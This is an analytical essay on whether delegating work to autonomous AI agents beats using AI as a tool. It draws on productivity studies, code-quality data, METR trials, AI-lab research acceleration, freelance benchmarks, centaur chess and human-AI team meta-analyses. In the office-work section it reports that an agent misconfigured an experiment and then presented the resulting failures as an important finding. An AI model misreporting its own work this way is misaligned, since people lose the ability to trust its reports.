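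The last column matters most for comparing tools and agents. If AI only wrote code, releases could rise by at most about 9%, however good the AI became. Interactive agents raised them by 20%. If that estimate is right, agents must also have helped with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. Autonomous agents create pull requests themselves, and they raised pull requests more than commits, which fits the same explanation. An agent's advantage over a tool therefore comes largely from how many stages it covers, as in the chaining model. The advantage should grow if agents can take over reviewing and releasing software, but writing code faster would add almost nothing on its own.

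### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online marketplaces, though more releases are worthwhile only if people want them. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, while additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

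In the three marketplaces with usage data, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps don't match users' tastes better, because such apps would attract at least a small audience. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the number of apps with a modest following may have increased even as the share fell. If new apps rose from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share finding an audience fell from 21% to 14%, the number with an audience would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Still, the flat totals make it unlikely that agents have produced many new hits.

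The extra apps may be poor, or they may be competing for a fixed amount of attention. In the second case, a company that used agents could take customers from competitors even though total usage stayed the same. That would be enough for the economic argument, which requires agents to win business but not to make customers better off. The marketplace data can't show whether this happened, because they don't identify which developers used agents. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

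### What happens inside companies?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills part of this gap with data from 718 companies that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking programmers' work. It compares companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. The timing depended partly on how long legal and security approval took, so it may have had little to do with how fast a company would have grown without AI.

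Like Demirer and colleagues, Chen and Stratton found larger effects from agents than from tools. AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though the increase in pull requests was not statistically significant. Agents raised commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

But Chen and Stratton found only small increases in the number of tasks and larger projects that engineers finished, and these could have been due to chance. For agents, they could rule out a gain of more than 12%. The tasks did not seem to have become bigger, either. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. This is more direct evidence of a review bottleneck than the GitHub study offers, because it comes from the reviews themselves.

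The estimates compare whole companies, including employees who rarely used AI, so they probably understate the effect on people who used it heavily. The data are also consistent with a 5% or 10% gain in finished work, which could easily pay for the agents.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports a larger estimate from Microsoft, which introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers operate by typing instructions in a text window, to its engineers. For engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, 2026, the study predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used one. By the end of April, the adopters had merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The effect was 29% in February and 20% in March and April,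 a decline that could be due to chance.

Microsoft's engineers already had autocomplete, a chatbot and an agent in their code editors before this gain, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of agent. It is therefore weak evidence of how an agent compares with a tool alone.

Self-selection is a problem here too, as it was for the 25% increase that Anthropic reported among users of its automated approval. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested a false rollout date of October 2025, they found no effect, which suggests that the early adopters were not already pulling ahead. But an engineer might still have started using an agent in January because a busy project was starting. The same engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this as an association, since busy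 weeks could increase both.

They also point out that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and that a merged pull request isn't the same as value. The same caution applies to figures companies quote to show how much they delegate. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. This shows that Stripe is willing to accept agents' work, but not how much it would have produced without them.

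The Microsoft data also bear on whether people adopt agents because agents perform better. Engineers had 216% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager were using it. They may have seen those colleagues getting more done or simply followed them, and similar people also tend to work together. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new agent but had 12% to 15% lower odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks, perhaps because the familiar product was good enough for some of them.

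### Does the code get worse?

Counts of commits and pull requests don't measure the work of maintaining bad code later. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied this work in public projects, most of which adopted agents between April and June 2025. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible use of AI from 167 that had already used AI-assisted editors, and matched both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

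| Average change after adopting an agent | Agent came first | AI-assisted editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +4% |
| Lines added | +77% | +1% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +17% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +35% |

When projects that already used AI-assisted editors switched to agents, the small increases in commits and lines of code could easily have been due to chance. The increase in complexity, which measures how hard the code is for a person to follow, was statistically significant and persisted for the six months the researchers followed. On these numbers, teams that switched got code that was harder to follow and almost no extra speed.

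However, complexity in this second group was already unusually high two months before the projects adopted agents, so the agents can't have caused all of it. The group was also compared with only 92 other projects. The contrast with Microsoft, where agents added 24% on top of AI-assisted editors, may reflect better agents in 2026. It may also arise because one study followed projects and the other followed people. A project can slow down while some of its members speed up, especially if their extra code creates work for everyone else.

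*Not All Agents Are Equal*, a September 2026 study of five autonomous agents in popular public projects, found less damage. Agents' pull requests contained signs of security problems no more often than people's did, and needed no more follow-up work per line. Agents differed more from one another than they did, overall, from people. Compared with the same baseline, the odds that developers later undid a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst.

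These results may overstate how well the agents perform, because people probably gave them small, clearly defined tasks. A firm that replaced its programmers with agents would have to give them the vague and difficult tasks too. The study also covers a limited period, and complexity can take years to become expensive. But it does show that agents don't inevitably harm quality, and that the choice of agent may matter more than the decision to use one.

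Review was again a bottleneck. Pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent each took several human reviews, and for some agents, automated reviews outnumbered human ones. *Vibe Coding* describes similar pressure in data from Faros AI, a company that monitors software teams. Among 22,000 developers, individuals kept their productivity gains through May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and serious failures per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. Faros AI tracked teams as their AI use increased but had no comparison group, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the growth in these problems.

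### What do controlled experiments find?

An experiment can avoid self-selection by assigning the tools people use. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked on the same kinds of programming problem with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested code and answered questions, and with an agent called OpenHands. They used the two in random order, with 40 minutes for each. The underlying AI models were about equally capable, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of autonomy.

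The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Successful solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working brought its total to 27.9 minutes, so delegating saved the students time but didn't produce solutions any sooner.

An employer would gain little from this saving unless the programmer did other work while waiting. By the fan-out formula, someone who gives 12.5 minutes of attention to a 27.9-minute task could run about two agents at once. The students worked on one task at a time, and some complained of just sitting there.

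Much of the agent's advantage came from doing chores without being asked. With Copilot, the students had to install the right software, run the code and copy error messages back into the chat themselves. This supports the claim that a finished task is worth more than advice. Yet 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, and on the whole the students did not want to switch to the agent. Code that a programmer doesn't understand is harder to check and change later, and a 40-minute exercise doesn't measure that extra difficulty.

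With so few participants, the size of the difference is uncertain. The time comparison is weaker still, because it includes only correct solutions and the students produced very few of those with Copilot. The students also used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent, which probably worked against the agent. On the other hand, three of the four researchers had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

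The best-known randomized trial is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, had 16 experienced programmers list tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to save time. The trial compared AI with no AI, not agents with tools, and models have improved greatly since.

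METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explained that they could no longer trust the results. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held some tasks back from the trial for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

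In METR's (2026) raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues think these figures probably understate the true gain, because the people and tasks missing from the study are the ones AI was expected to help most. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, is consistent with this view. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted would be substantially shorter with AI.

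Some programmers in the trial also couldn't say how long a task had taken them, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. The time that autonomy frees up is a large part of its supposed economic value, and an experiment that times one task after another can't measure it properly.

In a later METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), all participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gives a language model extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants couldn't hold back tasks and didn't have to work without AI, so the design avoids the main problems of the second trial. But it measures the benefit of a better model, which people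 could also use just for advice.

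## What has delegating to agents delivered in other work?

Programmers can often check an agent's work by running it. Most other professions can't check results as easily, so they are a harder test of delegation. AI companies' own research is the closest to software development because it involves a lot of programming, but it also involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

### AI research

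OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. In mid-August, their agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, the researcher had to intervene at least once instead of handing over the whole task.

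In November, OpenAI published new estimates of agents' success rates on tasks they did without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they stop giving agents the tasks that agents do badly, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved.

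An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand and the agent succeeds with probability p. The researcher spends c hours on instructions and checking, and redoes every failed task from scratch. The average time is then c + (1 − p) × T, so delegating saves time if:

c < p × T

The table applies this to OpenAI's estimates, using the middle of each range for T.

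| Time by hand | Success rate, March | Success rate, October | Longest c that saves time, March | Longest c that saves time, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 6 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

Agents fail more often at the longer tasks, but each success saves more. The calculation leaves out computing costs and assumes that the researcher spots every failure. But a failed run may need only a hint, which takes much less time than starting again.

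Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models. For a three-hour task, the longest worthwhile c would be 142 minutes for monitoring and 45 minutes for inference and serving code.

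Researchers still did nearly all the high-level planning themselves. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

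Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Why running time is not output

The 3.1 figure is based on agents' running time, which can rise because agents are doing more work or because they are wasting more time. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full agent-workday to the total, while a better agent that finishes an eight-hour job in one hour adds only an eighth of one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the figure to mean that agents produce over three days of research output for each day a person works. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully reads it as a measure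 of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

By October, agents at OpenAI were running for a total of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since early 2025, although the company's computing power had grown as well. OpenAI expects progress to be limited by the tasks that are hardest to automate, which is the weak-link problem again. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about jumps in code output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

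OpenAI's researchers are asking each other for less help, which is one sign that agents are really helping them. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical support also declined.

The best estimate of the effect on output comes from another company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance,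 which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. "AI assistance" includes advice as well as delegated work, so the figure doesn't isolate what agents add.

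OpenAI's researchers put a similar value on their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6), though the survey question was hypothetical.

The agents are also expensive. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If that raises a researcher's output by two thirds, the gain covers the cost only when the output was already worth at least $900,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and its researchers' work may well be worth that much, but most employers could not justify the same spending.

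### Long unattended work in mathematics

The most impressive results of long unattended work come from mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. As Live Science reported, they proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.)

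In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that any method must take exponentially long, but the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

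Requiring human approval would have slowed the Navier–Stokes work. If each of the 10,000 agents had asked the same person one question that took two minutes to answer, that person would have needed 333 hours to answer them all, almost four times as long as the whole search took.

The agents could work without approvals partly because a computer can check the result. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one, but does not have to work through the proof.

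When a program can check proofs, failed attempts take up little human time. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt at a theorem, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If a mathematician needed a day to check each attempt, checking them all would take 40 working years, but a program can reject the bad ones using only some computing. Agents can also check an intermediate result before they build on it, so a long proof, unlike other chains of steps, need not become less reliable with every step.

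Proofs written in ordinary language don't have this advantage. The Rundown AI describes a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released on October 6, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A proof checker would reject a step that relied on a sign error, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal version.

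All of this supports letting AI take many steps without a human check, but it doesn't support letting it act freely in the world, because a tool AI can also deliver a finished proof.

### Freelance projects

Most paid work has no equivalent of a proof checker. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) gives the time a professional took per project as a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9.

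An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models:

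| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Spending limit per project | Rate according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 | – |

Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

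The average project was worth $600. A client who tried Fable 5 first, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would save an average of 15.8%, or about $95, in freelancer fees. That is less than the agent's spending limit of $150. For Opus 4.8, the average saving would be $50, the same as its limit. Many runs cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would pick projects that suit the agent. But the client would also have to spend time checking the work.

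This work is difficult to check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions in the relevant software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The judge ranked the models well but accepted far too many projects. Even if it accepted every good project, at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were good, and at most 44% of the Opus 4.8 projects. A firm that delivered everything the judge accepted would therefore deliver mostly substandard work.

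In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice these flaws, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software, so the AI judge has some of the same weaknesses as the agents it is judging.

Agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. If the success rate is the same, delegating longer projects is better because each success saves more work.

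Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers entirely. But the scoring is also strict, since an agent gets no credit for a draft that a professional could finish in ten minutes.

### Office work

For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested agents on tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. It graded them by the standards it would apply to an employee's work and gave partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work.

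The agents were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave some models too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one.

Epoch dropped one task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that task. On the other tasks, a draft that meets 65% of the requirements may still give an employee a useful start, even though it is a failure for an agent working alone.

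Economy-wide data show modest changes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 indicators, seven of which showed no evidence of transformation as of May. It also found that employment trends across occupations were correlated with using AI to automate work, but not with using it to assist people. This is consistent with delegation affecting employment more than advice does, but a correlation can't establish that.

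Tools may have displaced some paid work too. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers who completed about 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' qualifications, work history and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while price became more useful. For much of this period, clients had chatbots rather than capable agents, so some clients may have done the work themselves with a tool. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours, so AI also creates some freelance work.

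### Does cheap checking explain the differences?

Agents have done better on some kinds of work than others partly because some work is easier to check. They have done best in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and badly on freelance projects, where a person has to inspect the files. They also got strong results on TasteVal, which gave frequent scores.

Agents can fail often even at tasks that engineers can check automatically. Tests can show whether OpenAI's serving code gives the right answers and how fast it runs, yet agents working on it succeeded only 25% of the time.

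What cheap checking does is reduce the cost of failure. If a firm keeps trying until an attempt passes, and attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ p

If an attempt costs $10 and checking it is free, a success costs $40 on average when 25% of attempts succeed, and about $13 when 79% do. If each check takes an hour of a $60-an-hour employee's time, those costs rise to $280 and about $89. Expensive checks therefore add more to the cost of each success when agents are less reliable.

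Agents may also be better at such work to begin with, because developers train reasoning models on it. The available figures can't separate this effect from the savings on failed attempts. They also can't separate either one from the advantage of a clear goal, since a task with a clear goal is usually easier to check.

A simpler explanation for the freelance results is also possible: agents are still bad at operating graphical software. If they improve at it, they should get better at both producing 3D models and judging them. Their work could then quickly become more successful and take less effort to check, even in fields that have no equivalent of a proof checker.

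## Does a person working with a tool beat an agent working alone?

Defenders of tool AI often claim that human judgment combined with machine calculation beats either one alone. If so, a firm that keeps people in charge works more slowly but can make up for it with higher quality. Opponents claim that as AI improves, the person first helps, then adds nothing, and finally makes the results worse. Both sides usually cite chess as evidence.

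### Advanced chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match of advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program (an engine) but chooses every move. "Freestyle" tournaments later admitted any mixture of people and engines. Players call a human-engine team a centaur. In 2005, two amateurs skilled with chess software won a freestyle tournament that grandmasters had also entered, and centaurs became a popular example in arguments that people would remain useful.

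In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern describes how the human role shrank in chess played with engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were leaving most of the play to engines, but still won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare openings.

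Tournament records broadly support this account, but Gwern's date may be too early. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred moves, but slightly less than half of the top performances when ranked by average error. This suggests that freestyle players found the best move more often than engines did but made larger mistakes when they missed it.

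Centaurs were still slightly ahead of engines playing alone in 2014, according to the tournament director's report, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). After 18 of the 29 rounds, they led by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. If the two sides were equally strong, one would lead by at least this much about 7% of the time. The centaurs also had the advantage of playing White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games.

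Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concludes that their advantage lay mainly in the opening. They scored 65% with White, compared with 56% for the engines, but only 44% with Black. One private engine on unusually powerful computers scored evenly against them, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists a centaur team as the eventual winner, but 25 of the 30 entrants played mostly or always as centaurs, so a centaur win was likely even if centaurs had no advantage. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

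Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games from the 2014 event in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them, the blunder was a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move. These are a small share of the tournament's 435 scheduled games, but a few changed results matter when most games are draws.

Correspondence chess gives people a better chance, because they have days to think about a move and may use engines. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, publishes the results of every world championship final:

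| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

Even the last figure overstates how often good players still win. One competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players were decisive. Edwards, the champion, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error. The next final had produced 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023, according to Uski's count in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023). Nine wins appeared the following month, after one of the players died. The final ended with ten joint champions.

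These draws show that a person with an engine can rarely beat another person with an engine. No engine played alone in these finals, so the draws don't show that people make an engine play worse. Unlike most work, chess also has a point beyond which extra skill doesn't change the result, because a game ends in a draw once both sides avoid serious mistakes.

Edwards gives an example of how people used to improve on the engines' analysis. In one game, a published analysis and the engines of the time favored a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He had prepared a different move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to find. He thinks modern engines, which use neural networks, have removed most such chances. The main one left is slow maneuvering behind fixed pawns, and in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) he advises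 choosing openings that lead to such positions. He also warns players to give up favorite openings that the engines rate poorly. So a person can still help by choosing what kind of game to play, but can do harm by sticking to openings out of habit.

People disagree about how far the chess example extends. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) shared Gwern's prediction that useful human-machine teams would last no more than ten years. A commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to other human work because it has limited options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have written books that generalized from it. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't show that other jobs will follow chess.

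### Experiments outside chess

A proper test must compare the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

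On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns, using the same design and equally accurate AI:

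| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling a program that can.

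The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better performer on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19), but this gain could have been due to chance because only 34 comparisons involved such tasks. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. This may be because creative tasks can require both ideas, which people do well, and routine detail, which AI can fill in.

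In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so these systems were tools by Karnofsky's definition. "AI alone" means that nobody reviewed the AI's answer. The experiments therefore compare advice with unreviewed decisions, but not with agents that carry out long tasks.

The standard is also strict because an experimenter picks the better performer after seeing the scores, which favors whichever one was lucky, while a firm has to choose in advance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also raises a question about timing. It notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023.

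Most of that research predates chatbots. The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find studies of generative AI, extract the results and update the analysis automatically. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the combination beats one from the better performer about 40% of the time.

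The 171 comparisons come from only 54 experiments, and without eight outliers the gap shrinks to −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, the new studies barely overlap with the old ones and show a gap in the same direction.

Medical diagnosis is an exception. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors. For example, suppose three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if they all make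 the same errors, it is right only 80%. Pooling opinions is different from having one doctor review the AI's advice, and a hospital would have to pay for every extra opinion.

### How people make good advice worse

A person who reviews AI can fail in two ways: by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by overruling right advice (under-reliance). Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that the person spoils a right one. Then:

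accuracy together = p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × c

The person improves accuracy only if they correct more of the AI's answers than they spoil. In the hotel-review experiment, accuracy fell from the AI's 73% to 69%, so people must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers. In the bird experiment, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its wrong answers.

Over-reliance can be severe. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. If c is in that range and the AI is right 90% of the time, the radiologists do better than the AI alone only if they wrongly reject fewer than about 2% to 5% of its right answers. The testers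 who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were even worse at catching errors.

Better AI can make people less careful. In another experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. The review also cites evidence of the opposite error, where people gave too little weight to correct advice. A firm can't fix both errors by telling its staff to trust AI more or less, because they need to know when to trust it.

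Gwern adds that people who rarely act lose the skill to check, like drivers who always follow GPS directions. He points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts whether pilots still make flying safer on balance. But accident records don't count the crashes pilots prevented, so they can't show whether he is right. Loss of skill would lower c over time, and short experiments would miss it. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects how well people learn and retain skills.

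### When does the person add value?

The formula shows how the same reviewer can go from helping to harming. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the AI's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones:

| AI alone | AI with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 93.2% |
| 96% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 97.5% |

When the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer prevents 3.2 errors per hundred tasks. Ten-minute checks at $60 an hour cost $1,000 per hundred tasks, so they save money only if an error costs more than about $310.

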